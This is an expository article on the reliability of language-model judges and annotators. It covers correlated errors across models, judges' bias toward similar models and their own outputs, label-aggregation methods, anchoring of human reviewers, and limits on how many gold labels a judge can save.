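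Ten annotators also have a slight advantage over nine. The human figures imply an average *φ* of 0.08 to 0.16, at which nine people would be worth about 3.9 to 5.5 independent votes. The annotators have a bigger advantage because their majority vote sets the gold label. If most of them misread an item, the gold label repeats their mistake, and models that read it correctly are marked wrong. The comparison can therefore show that models err together in ways that people don't, but it can't measure the errors that most people share.

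The answer also depends on what the panel is supposed to match. Li and colleagues ran 32 models on the same three datasets and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes by Kohli's measure. When they compared the panel's mix of labels with the mix among the 100 people, the 32 models matched it as well as 2.3 to 3.8 human labels drawn at random. They estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would match it only as well as 2.4 to 4.0 human labels.

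### Choosing the same wrong answer

With more than two possible labels, annotators who are wrong can choose different labels, and an agreement filter will then remove the item. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and to a task of matching CVs with jobs.

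On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

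Suppose Ann and Ben each answer four-option questions with 80% accuracy. If their errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong options, they are both wrong on 4% of questions and agree on a wrong answer on 1.3%, so 98.0% of their agreed answers are correct. If their errors are instead correlated with a *φ* of 0.39, and they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, they agree on a wrong answer on 6.1% of questions. Only 92.0% of their agreed answers are then correct, which is four times the error rate.

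Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same architecture, gave the same wrong answer more often. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than either. In their regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong, while coming from the same company added only about two percentage points.

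Models may make the same mistakes because they share training data, but the questions could also be the cause. Accurate models miss mainly the hardest questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong option. Some questions also have a wrong answer in the key, so models that all answer them correctly will appear to share an error. Neither explanation helps someone who knows only that the models agree.

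The problem also occurs in specialised subjects. When models got legal questions wrong in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Shared errors can be rare when the models are strong and the answers precise. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a whole panel of models agreed on a wrong answer to only six of 198 science problems. After examining all six, the researchers set two aside. In the other four, the models had followed a common convention or shortcut, such as reporting an energy change per mole when the problem called for something else.

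### How shared errors inflate scores

Shared errors also distort tests that use one model's answers as gold labels for another. Kim and colleagues scored models this way on both leaderboards. The judge marks an answer correct only if it matches the judge's own, so it marks shared mistakes as correct and marks correct answers as wrong wherever the judge itself made a mistake.

Suppose the judge is right on 80% of four-option questions, the correlation *φ* between the judge being right and a model being right is 0.39 for every model it tests, and the judge and model choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 60% then gives the same correct answer as the judge on 55.6% of the questions and the same wrong answer on 9.4%, so it scores 65%.

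| True accuracy | Score from the judge |
|---|---|
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 81% |

The real 30-point gap between the weakest and strongest models shrinks to 16 points. With independent, evenly spread errors, the weakest model would have scored only 51%, so shared errors explain its inflated score. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern in practice, with judges overrating models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or with the same architecture, and underrating stronger ones.

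A judge that reads and assesses answers could in principle avoid this, because it doesn't have to match them against its own answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested nine such judges in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). The models being evaluated answered 8,707 difficult questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Each judge then marked the written answers without seeing the correct ones.

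To measure similarity, the researchers devised a relative of kappa called CAPA:

CAPA = (*O* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

*O* is the average probability, across questions, that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each model gives to the options. *C* is the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies if their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, *C* is 0.653. If they match on 76.4% of questions, as in the example above, CAPA is 0.32. Unlike *φ*, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

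AI judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for true accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time, but their actual multiple-choice accuracies were 41% for Qwen2.5-7B and 51% for Llama-3.1-70B. The bias extended to similar models from other families, so barring a judge from marking its own answers or those of other models in its family doesn't remove it.

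Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which is consistent with the leaderboard results. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but newer judges still share many errors.

### Judges with a different design

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares ordinary language-model judges with decision models, which give a probability for each permitted label and write no text. One might expect decision models to make different mistakes from judges that reason before answering. The paper tests two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

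The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of human ratings, 84 in all, and looked up the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. The researchers estimated that independent errors would produce 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

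These percentages cover only each decision model's most confident errors, and some of those may be defensible readings. Where several people had rated an item, they had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models still repeated its answer more often than expected, by 19 to 34 points on six of the seven sets and 9 points on the seventh.

A filter that required Jev to be confident and a language model to agree would therefore let nearly all of these errors through. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar limit when they used a decision model for confident cases and a language model for the rest. With language models of this class, the combination never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when they used the gold labels to decide which cases to send to the language model. The combination did save money, since the language models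 cost at least 16 times as much to run.

In their data, annotators also agreed with each other more than with the gold labels, which is a warning sign of shared mistakes. If two annotators' errors are independent and the gold labels are right, they should agree with each other less than with the gold labels. Ann and Ben, for example, have a kappa of 0.60 with the truth but only 0.36 with each other. On a set of learners' essays, however, Jev and the language models had an average weighted kappa of 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with the human labels, and the other six sets showed the same pattern. Errors in the human labels, or a shared habit of marking too strictly, could also cause this pattern.

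In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), AI judges tried to predict which of two designs had won a real trial with users, and the gold labels were the measured results. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than they agreed with the results.

### Modelling the dependence

One response is to estimate which judges err together and discount their agreement. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan do this with a model that physicists use for interacting magnets. Let *vⱼ* be 1 if judge *j* votes yes and 0 if it votes no. For items with a given true label, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

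exp(∑ *hⱼvⱼ* + ∑ *wⱼₖvⱼvₖ*),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number *hⱼ* is higher for a judge that votes yes more readily, and *wⱼₖ* is positive if two judges tend to vote yes together. Both can differ between items whose true label is yes and those whose true label is no. The log-odds that the true label is yes are then

*c* + ∑ *aⱼvⱼ* + ∑ *bⱼₖvⱼvₖ*,

where *aⱼ* and *bⱼₖ* are the differences between the two cases. A negative *bⱼₖ* means that two yes votes together count for less than the sum of their separate weights. If all the *bⱼₖ* are zero, the rule becomes an ordinary weighted vote, though with different weights from those that an assumption of independence would give.

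The researchers prove that adding judges can't make up for ignoring dependence by constructing a case in which every judge is better than chance. When the correct label is no, the votes are mixed, with a majority for no. When it is yes, the judges vote as a bloc, usually for yes but sometimes for no. A very lopsided vote for no is therefore a sign that the correct label is yes, but a method that assumes independence treats it as overwhelming evidence for no. Real panels may never behave quite like this, but the proof shows that a near-unanimous vote isn't always evidence for the label it favours.

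They tested the method with six language models on three tasks, without using gold labels to fit it:

| Accuracy | Relevance of a passage | Toxicity of a comment | Correctness of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising model, same links for both true labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, different links for each true label | 90% | 79% | 68% |

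The gains are much larger than those Kohli got from reweighting votes, but the comparison leaves out the best single judge. The method also needs a lot of data as panels grow. Six judges form 15 pairs and 20 form 190, and the more flexible version estimates two numbers for each pair. The method's biggest limit is that it still infers the true labels from the votes. If all six judges mistake a certain kind of sarcastic comment for a sincere one, their votes on it look just like their votes on sincere comments.

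Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, model the causes of shared errors instead of the links between judges. They assume that scores reflect quality and also confounders, which are hidden influences such as length that affect several judges at once. The method starts from *Θ*, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, and splits it into two parts:

*Θ* = *S* − *L*.

*S* contains a few direct links between particular judges, while *L* contains a few factors that influence many of them. One version of the method, CARE-SVD, treats the strongest factor in *L* as quality and weights the judges by how much they respond to it. CARE-Tensor, designed for categories and preferences, instead compares groups of judges that appear independent once quality and the confounders are fixed.

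With 11 to 20 small judges, CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets of numerical ratings. The largest reduction, 26.8%, was relative to a majority vote on UltraFeedback, a set of rated chatbot answers. Simple averaging is a more natural rival for numerical ratings, and against that the reduction was about 9%. The results for categories and preferences varied more:

| Accuracy | Majority vote | Best earlier method | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
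|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer answer | 69.8% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

Zhao and colleagues count CARE as the best method on five of the six datasets, but they use whichever version, CARE-SVD or CARE-Tensor, scored better on each dataset. CARE-SVD did worse than a majority vote on three of the six. Someone without gold labels could not have used these scores to choose a version, although CARE-Tensor would have been a safe choice here because it beat the majority vote on all six.

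CARE can recover quality when a bias is weaker than quality or affects only some of the judges. In a set of peer reviews, for example, it isolated a secondary factor whose correlation with review length was 0.49. But if length is the strongest influence on all the judges, CARE-SVD will treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when this might happen, so outside labels would still be needed in those cases.

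### Finding doubtful labels despite consensus

Another response is to leave the panel's labels unchanged and look for signs that some of them are unreliable. Contradictions are the clearest sign. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two judges both accept both claims, we can tell that they share an error without knowing which claim is false.

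The rate of shared errors is at least the share of pairs in which both judges accept both contradictory claims. In the paper's illustration, two judges both accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The test proves those six shared errors. In the other four pairs, at least one judge rejects the true claim, so its answers are consistent and the test misses the shared error. Judges trained to avoid contradictions would make almost all their errors this way, and the test would detect very few of them.

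Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, combine several weaker signs into a score called SCUR, for Structured Cross-fitted Uncertainty Risk. They fit a model of how each judge responds to the preference that the panel shares, and use it to predict each judge's verdict on an item from the other judges' responses. Three things then raise an item's risk:

- *U*: the predicted preference between the two answers is close to even.
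- *C*: the judges are unsure, or their confidence doesn't fit the prediction from the rest of the panel.
- *S*: verdicts are sensitive to changes such as swapping the answers or using stricter instructions.

Each sign becomes a percentile between 0 and 1 relative to other unlabelled items, and the score is

SCUR = 1 − [(1 − *U*)(1 − *C*)(1 − *S*)]^(1/3).

When no altered prompts are available, the score uses only *U* and *C*, with a square root. A single extreme value can push the score close to 1. For example, every judge voted for the wrong answer on one Chatbot Arena item. Its *U* and *C* were unremarkable at 0.65 and 0.48, but it was among the items most sensitive to changes in the prompt, and its SCUR was 0.97.

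The researchers ranked items by risk and checked the majority's labels in the safest half:

| Test set | Errors in all labels | Errors in safest half, SCUR | Errors in safest half, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

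Most of the improvement comes from ranking items by uncertainty, which the simpler methods also do. SCUR adds 0.2 to 2.7 points, and the last two results come from only 83 and 40 test items per trial. SCUR was the best of the five methods at separating right from wrong labels when at least 80% of the judges agreed, which is when counting votes helps least. But even in the safest half of Chatbot Arena, nearly one label in five differed from the human preference.

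SCUR can detect a shared error when changing the prompt or examining the judges' confidence exposes it. A panel that confidently prefers the longer answer under every prompt would get low values for all three signs, so SCUR would place its errors among the safest items. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct label when judges share a bias.

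## A strong model as an additional annotator

Because language models share many errors with one another, a model's agreement with people may be better evidence that a label is correct than its agreement with another model. How much better depends on whether the model votes alongside human annotators, vetoes their labels, flags doubtful labels for experts to check, or replaces the annotators. In Themis, GPT-4 can both veto human ratings and replace them.

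### What each role requires

Suppose people label 1,000 yes-or-no items and are each right 90% of the time, while a model is right 75% of the time. The table compares two such models, one whose errors are independent of the people's errors and one that repeats 60% of each person's errors, including errors that other people avoid.

| Role of the model | Independent errors | Repeats 60% of human errors |
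|---|---|---|
| Third vote beside two people | 945 labels correct | 882 labels correct |
| Veto on one person's labels | Keeps 700, of which 96.4% are correct | Keeps 770, of which 92.2% are correct |
| Detector for one person's errors | Experts check 300 labels and find 75 of the 100 errors | Experts check 230 labels and find 40 of the 100 errors |
| Replacement for people | 750 labels correct | 750 labels correct |

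A third vote changes the result only when the two people disagree, which happens on 180 items here. The model's accuracy therefore matters only on those items. If the model repeats people's errors, the majority of three does worse than one person working alone.

A veto can improve the labels even when the model is less accurate than the people it checks, as long as it rejects a larger share of the wrong labels than of the correct ones. If it accepts a share *a* of the correct labels and a share *b* of the wrong ones, the odds that a surviving label is correct are *a*/*b* times the original odds. The veto also discards some correct labels, 225 of them in the first column.

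A model used as a detector misses the same errors as one used as a veto, but its false alarms take up experts' time instead of removing correct labels. A model that replaces the human annotators needs to be about as accurate as they are, because nobody else labels the items to catch its errors. Whether it repeats human errors doesn't affect the number of correct labels, but it does matter whether its errors resemble those of the models that the labels will later be used to test.

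### Weighting a model's vote

A strong classifier may deserve more than one vote, and a weak one less. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, set the weight by comparing the classifier's record with the annotators'. Their method works with any classifier that gives a probability for each possible label. It combines these probabilities with the human labels in a weighted average:

probability of label *k* = (*w*ₘ*p*ₘ(*k*) + ∑ *wⱼpⱼ*(*k*)) / (*w*ₘ + ∑ *wⱼ*).

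Here *p*ₘ(*k*) is the classifier's probability for label *k*, and the sums run over the people who labelled the item. Each person's label also becomes a set of probabilities. The label they chose gets *P*, the average rate at which annotators match the majority label, and the other labels share the remaining 1 − *P* equally.

The weights come from items that several people labelled:

*wⱼ* = 1 − (1 − *sⱼ*) / (1 − *B*)

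*w*ₘ = [1 − (1 − *A*) / (1 − *B*)] × √*n*.

*sⱼ* is how often annotator *j* agrees with the others, *A* is how often the classifier matches the majority label, and *n* is the average number of human labels per item. *B* is the score from always guessing the most common label, so an annotator or classifier that scores no higher than *B* gets a weight of 0.

Suppose *B* is 0.5, *P* is 0.85 and items have two human labels on average. Ann agrees with the other annotators 80% of the time and Ben 70%, which gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. A classifier that matches the majority 85% of the time gets a weight of 0.7 × √2, or 0.99. Ann calls a summary coherent and Ben calls it incoherent. If the classifier gives "coherent" a probability of 30%, the weighted average for "coherent" is 44% and Ben's label wins. If the classifier gives it 45%, the average is 51% and Ann's label wins. Both of the classifier's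 probabilities are below 50%, so a method that counted its answer as a plain vote would treat the two cases alike.

Goh and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 photographs that people had sorted into ten categories, deliberately using labels from the less accurate annotators. Each method ranked the majority-vote labels from most to least doubtful. The table shows how many times more wrong labels it found among the most doubtful ones than a random selection would contain, using the weaker of two classifiers:

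| Method | 100 most doubtful | 500 most doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene, human labels only | 13.3 | 8.5 |
| Dawid–Skene, classifier as an extra annotator | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| Classifier alone | 19.2 | 10.2 |
| CROWDLAB | 17.8 | 11.8 |

Adding the classifier to Dawid–Skene as one more annotator made the results worse. One likely reason is that the researchers had trained the classifier on the majority votes of the same human annotators, so its errors were not independent of theirs. Dawid–Skene also ignores how confident the classifier is.

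CROWDLAB has the same dependence, because it measures both the classifier and the annotators against human agreement. The tests also covered only images, where a trained classifier can be very accurate. Judging whether a story is coherent may be harder for both the classifier and people.

### Two vetoes in PADMÉ

Chang and colleagues used vetoes to clean the customer-service conversations on which they later tested 25 models. To make each pair of conversations, they instructed an agent to perform at two of three levels (bad, adequate or good) on a quality such as friendliness, and they labelled the conversation with the better instructions as the better one. These labels can be wrong if the agent ignores its instructions or if the difference does not show in the conversations.

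Two small language models then compared the conversations without seeing the instructions or the label. Nemotron Lightning 3.5 went first, and gpt-oss-120b judged the pairs that it had passed. Either could veto a pair by preferring the conversation that the label called worse. To check the result, six people judged 150 pairs, three people to a pair, also without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts. The counts below follow from the reported percentages:

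| | Pairs | Human majority agrees with label | Human majority disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 150 | 110 (73.3%) | 40 |
| Vetoed by Nemotron | 36 | 14 (38.9%) | 22 |
| Vetoed by gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 8 (80.0%) | 2 |
| Kept | 104 | 88 (84.6%) | 16 |

The filter raised agreement from 73.3% to 84.6% and kept 69% of the pairs. Nearly all the improvement came from Nemotron, which had already raised agreement to 84.2% before gpt-oss-120b was applied. Nemotron accepted 87% of the labels that people supported and 45% of those they rejected, so the odds of being right were almost twice as high for the labels it accepted as for the full set. gpt-oss-120b accepted 92% of the supported labels and 89% of the rejected ones, so its decisions were barely related to whether a label was right.

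Wrong labels were harder to catch in the second veto because Nemotron had already accepted them, and a judge with similar weaknesses would accept them too. The second judge, gpt-oss-120b, had also written the steering instructions and played the agent in about a third of the conversations. In the human-checked sample, it vetoed none of the 42 remaining pairs in which it had played the agent, although people disagreed with seven of those labels. It vetoed ten of the other 72. This doesn't prove favouritism, because its own conversations may have differed more clearly in quality, but it is a reason to choose a judge that had no part in making the data.

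The benefit also varied with the quality being judged. Agreement on friendliness was already 90% and rose to 93%. Agreement on clarity of communication rose from 62% to 81%, but only 26 of the 50 pairs remained. The human verdicts are uncertain too, since all three people agreed on only 77 of the 150 pairs.

When a judge vetoed a pair, Chang and colleagues generated new conversations from the same instructions, up to twice. These retries supplied 230 of the final 1,000 pairs, but the human check covered only first attempts. Labels from retries may be less accurate, because their instructions had already failed at least once and each new attempt is another chance for both judges to accept a wrong label.

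### Sending disputed labels to experts

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2025), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues used models to detect possible labelling errors. They took 160 examples from each of four datasets that record whether a text is factually consistent with a source. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 judged each example under four prompts, and the researchers averaged the probabilities. Where the average favoured a different label from the recorded one, two of the researchers relabelled the example without seeing either label, then discussed any disagreements.

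In one example, the source text describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the generated text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The label in the dataset was "inconsistent," but the models gave "consistent" a probability of 98%, and the experts also judged the text consistent.

| Dataset | Labels the models disputed | Labels the experts found wrong |
|---|---|---|
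| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Between 6% and 21% of all recorded labels were therefore wrong. A caption in the paper mistakenly describes this range as the share of label errors that the models detected. That share is unknown, because the experts checked only disputed labels. Where the models agreed with a wrong label, the error stayed in the data and the researchers counted the label as correct.

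Across the four datasets, the experts overturned about 46% of the disputed labels. A random check would have found errors in at least 13% of labels, so using the models to choose which labels to check helped the experts find errors at most about three and a half times as often. The models helped even though they were no more accurate than the labels they checked. On a combined measure of accuracy, the models scored 0.83 against the corrected labels, while the original labels scored 0.87.

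When the models assigned a probability above 95% to a label other than the recorded one, the recorded label was wrong in more than two-thirds of cases. When the models disagreed with low confidence, the experts usually sided with the recorded label. A project with little expert time can therefore have its experts review the most confident disagreements first.

For training data, Nahum and colleagues tried leaving out the experts and either removing the flagged examples or reversing their labels. When applied only to confident disagreements, both methods improved a small model trained on the data, by up to 4%. Removing or reversing the same number of examples at random did not produce this gain. Reversal worked better than removal at high confidence. If 90 labels are flagged and 60 are wrong, reversing all 90 corrects 60 but makes 30 correct labels wrong, whereas removal discards all 90 examples.

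The corrections also changed how models scored and ranked. GPT-4's score for separating consistent from inconsistent texts rose from 0.81 to 0.93, which moved it from third place to first among nine models. A smaller model trained on the uncorrected data fell from second place to eighth. GPT-4's gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the experts reconsidered a label only when GPT-4 and PaLM 2 together disagreed with it, so every correction moved the labels towards those two models' joint judgement. However, models that had no part in the flagging also improved. A version of Mistral, for example, rose from 0.73 to 0.82, although it may share some of the errors that the check missed.

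Detectors can also check labels that a model produced. In Lin, Shi and colleagues' *ACT as Human* (2025), one model labels images or text, the same model or another acts as a critic by estimating the probability that each label is wrong, and people review the labels with the highest estimates. The researchers measured the share of errors corrected for every possible number of labels reviewed, then averaged the results. Reviewing labels at random would score 50%. On one set of photographs labelled by GPT-4o, the best score was 78.3% with GPT-4o as its own critic and 80.3% with another model. A different model was usually the better critic, but often by a small margin.

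Lin and colleagues report that models trained on the partly reviewed labels came within two percentage points of models trained on human labels on most datasets, while saving up to 90% of the human work. They treat human labels as correct, so this comparison can't show where the human labels are wrong.

### Anchoring

Reviewing a model's label is quicker than labelling from scratch, but seeing the label can bias the reviewer towards it. This effect, called anchoring, raises agreement whether or not the labels get better.

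Suppose Ann and a model are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no items, with independent errors. If Ann labels first, they agree on 68% of the items, and 94.1% of those labels are correct. Now suppose Ann sees the model's label first, and half the time she accepts it without thinking and otherwise judges for herself. They agree on 84% of the items, but only 85.7% of the agreed labels are correct. If yes and no are equally common, their kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.68.

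In *Value FULCRA*, three people with master's degrees in psychology labelled 200 samples from scratch and also revised GPT-4's labels. They agreed with one another much more when revising, which Yao and colleagues took as confirmation that GPT-4's labels were valid. The annotators did say that many of the labels were reasonable. But people who defer to the same suggestion will also agree with one another, so the higher agreement could reflect anchoring rather than good labels. Anchoring could also explain why people made few changes where GPT-4's answers under different prompts agreed.

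*SODA-EVAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2024) measured how people's ratings changed after they saw GPT-4's criticisms. Five people rated 100 chatbot responses from 1 to 5, then saw a list of the problems GPT-4 had found in each response and could revise their ratings. They did not see GPT-4's own rating.

| Average correlation | Before seeing GPT-4's list | After |
|---|---|---|
| Between each person and the group average | 0.75 | 0.86 |
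| With GPT-4's rating | 0.73 | 0.82 |

People changed their ratings only when GPT-4 had listed a problem, and mostly lowered them. Some of these changes were probably corrections. In a separate check of 200 examples, annotators accepted 86% of GPT-4's findings on average, so the list would often have included a real contradiction that a reader had missed. But the remaining findings could have misled people, and the experiment had no group that rated the responses twice without the list. The rise therefore combines corrected mistakes, anchoring and the effect of rating the responses a second time.

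Accepting a label can also be less work than rejecting it. In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021) gave crowd workers texts in which names were linked to Wikipedia pages. The workers could confirm a link, remove it, or search for a better page. When two models and the original human annotators had all chosen the same link, at least two of three workers confirmed it more than 95% of the time.

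Ding and colleagues contrast this with a dataset that people had labelled from scratch, where all three annotators agreed on 16% of the labels and two agreed on another 26%. They discuss the "default effect", people's tendency to accept the option in front of them, as a difference between the two methods. The contrast exaggerates the size of this effect, because the two figures come from different texts and three sources had already agreed on the confirmed links. Confirming a link is also an easier task than choosing one, because a link can be good enough to accept even if the annotator would have chosen a different one.

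A cleaner experiment would give different people correct labels, deliberately wrong labels or no labels for the same items. It would measure anchoring directly by comparing how often people accepted the wrong labels with how often people given no labels made the same mistakes.

For an agreement filter, it is safest to collect human labels before anyone sees the model's. The expert checks by Nahum and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues both hid the model's labels from the experts. Hiding them may not be enough if annotators consult a chatbot. Nahum and colleagues disabled copying on their crowdsourcing page to make this harder, but workers could still retype the text.

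### Testing whether a model can replace people

Whether a model is good enough to replace human annotators depends partly on which annotators it would replace. In the factual-consistency study, the models scored 0.83 against the corrected labels, while a majority vote of three crowd workers scored 0.53. The workers had little screening and no special training, and the researchers rejected nearly half of their submissions. The corrected labels also favour the models, because the experts never checked the labels that the models accepted. A model that beats these workers may still be worse than trained annotators.

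Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a formal comparison in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three human annotators and a modest set of items that they have all labelled, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one person, say Ann.
2. On each item, see whether Ann's label or the model's is closer to the labels of the remaining people. A tie counts for both.
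3. Test statistically whether the model's share of wins falls short of Ann's by less than a set allowance.
4. Repeat for each person. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The allowance reflects the money and time that the model saves. The researchers suggest 0.2 for replacing experts and 0.1 for replacing crowd workers, since experts cost more.

Such an allowance can hide a large difference in accuracy. Suppose three experts are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no items and a model is right 75% of the time, all with independent errors. The model beats Ann on 6.3% of the items, Ann beats the model on 18.3%, and they tie on the rest. The model trails by 12 percentage points, so it would fail at an allowance of 0.1. With enough items it would pass at 0.2, even though replacing an expert with it would raise the error rate from 10% to 25%.

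The test also treats the other human annotators' labels as the standard, so a model that shares their biases will do well. A model could even pass by reproducing their mistakes exactly, which would make it useless for detecting or vetoing those mistakes. Passing is therefore evidence that a model can do the annotators' job, but not that it can check their work.

### How many gold labels a judge can save

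Researchers can use a judge to reduce the number of human labels they need. Suppose they want to estimate how often a new model answers correctly. The judge marks a very large set of answers, and people supply gold labels for a small random sample of them. The researchers use this sample to estimate the judge's average error, then correct the overall score for it.

If *r* is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones, the best correction of this kind multiplies the number of gold labels needed for a given precision by 1 − *r*². With *r* = 0.6, 640 gold labels give the same precision as 1,000 without the correction.

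Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge's marks are no more accurate than the answers of the model it evaluates, no such method can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half.

A yes-or-no test shows why. Suppose the new model answers 90% of the questions correctly and the judge marks 90% of the answers correctly. The judge's errors are then as common as the wrong answers it is supposed to find. The number of gold labels needed depends on where those errors fall:

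| Judge's errors | Gold labels needed to match 1,000 without a judge |
|---|---|
| All are correct answers marked wrong | 556 |
| Independent of the model's errors | 610 |
| Correlated with the model's errors (*φ* = 0.39) | 781 |

The first row is the best possible case for this judge. The last row uses the average correlation in Kohli's panel, at which the judge reduces the number of gold labels needed by only 22%.

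The ceiling matters most for new models that are better than any available judge. It does not apply when the judge is more accurate than the model. If the judge marks 95% of the answers correctly and the model answers 70% correctly, with independent errors, about 218 gold labels are enough. A judge can also exceed the ceiling on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it, because the limit depends on how accurately the judge marks answers, not on whether it could have produced them.

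## When a judge checks its own output

In the last of the three Themis checks, GPT-4 rereads its own evaluations, so no second annotator is there to catch what it missed.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs beyond what their quality warrants. For example, GPT-4 shows self-preference if it usually picks its own stories over equally good ones by another model. Self-verification is a task in which a model checks whether its own earlier output is correct. Self-preference can make this check too lenient, but an impartial model will also pass a mistake if it lacks the information to detect it. Circular validation occurs when a model helps set the labels later used to score it or a related model. This can inflate the score even if the model isn't biased towards its own answers.

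Evaluation inspection is a limited kind of self-verification, since GPT-4 doesn't check whether the rating itself is correct. Hu and colleagues tested Themis against human ratings, so their validation wasn't circular. It would have been circular if they had turned the filtered ratings into a test and ranked GPT-4 on it.

### Why the wrong labels decide the matter

Suppose 800 of 1,000 labels are right and a checker accepts 95% of the right ones. The accuracy of the labels it keeps depends on how many wrong ones it accepts:

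| Wrong labels accepted | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Accuracy of kept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 760 | 20 | 97.4% |
| 30% | 760 | 60 | 92.7% |
| 80% | 760 | 160 | 82.6% |
| 95% | 760 | 190 | 80.0% |

A checker that accepts 80% of the wrong labels barely improves the data, even though it still gives the correct verdict on 800 of the 1,000. Rejecting right labels does less harm to the accuracy of the kept labels. If the checker accepted only 75% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones, 90.9% of the kept labels would be right, and the main drawback would be a lower yield.

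### How readily models accept their own mistakes

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, which ranged from Sudoku and school mathematics to graduate science questions. The models judged answers that they had written themselves, answers from their own family and answers from other families. The researchers measured the benefit as

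verifier gain = accuracy of accepted answers − accuracy of all answers.

In the example above, the gain is 12.7 points if the checker accepts 30% of the wrong labels and 2.6 points if it accepts 80%.

Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that solved more problems also gave more accurate verdicts overall. However, they accepted a larger share of the wrong answers that they or models in their own family had written, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Verifiers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

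Part of the contrast arises because a model that solves 95% of the problems can gain at most 5 points by checking itself, but could add up to 40 points by checking a model that solves 60%. A strong model's few mistakes also tend to be on the hardest problems, where any verifier would struggle. Lu and colleagues suggest that a second check also adds little for Qwen3 and DeepSeek models because they already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appear in 96% of Qwen3 outputs and 73% of DeepSeek outputs, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

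Gains were also larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, but checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as stating it.

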